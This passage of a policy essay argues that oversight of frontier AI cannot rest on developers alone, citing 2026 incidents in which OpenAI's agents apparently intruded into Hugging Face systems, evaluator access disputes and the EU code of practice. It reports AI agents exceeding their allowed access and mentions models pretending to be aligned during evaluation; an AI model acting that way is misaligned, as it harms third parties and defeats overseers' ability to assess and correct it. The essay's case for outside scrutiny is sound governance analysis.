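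The 2026 incidents are fairly strong evidence against relying on developers alone. Hugging Face found the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and it found the fourth because METR was about to see the transcripts. Two companies and a handful of incidents are a small sample, and routine monitoring may have prevented others that never became public. Still, the two companies' safety teams were among the best-resourced in the industry.

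Developers also argue that few outsiders have the expertise to evaluate their models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator must meet: independence, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and the skill to notice when an evaluation has failed, for instance because the model is pretending to be aligned. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, developers should use outside evaluators in many cases, but are excused if they searched and could not find anyone qualified.

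This is partly true. Most frontier research happens inside the companies, and the investigators at OpenAI admitted that their AI assistants had made errors that they took some time to catch. But the same investigation suggests that access limited them more than expertise did. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied about 1,300, and they substantially revised their report. They had the skill to see what was missing but could not get it without OpenAI's agreement. Darlington's regulator also lacked the expertise at first, but it could hire Parnas, and Ontario Hydro could not refuse him access because it needed the regulator's licence.
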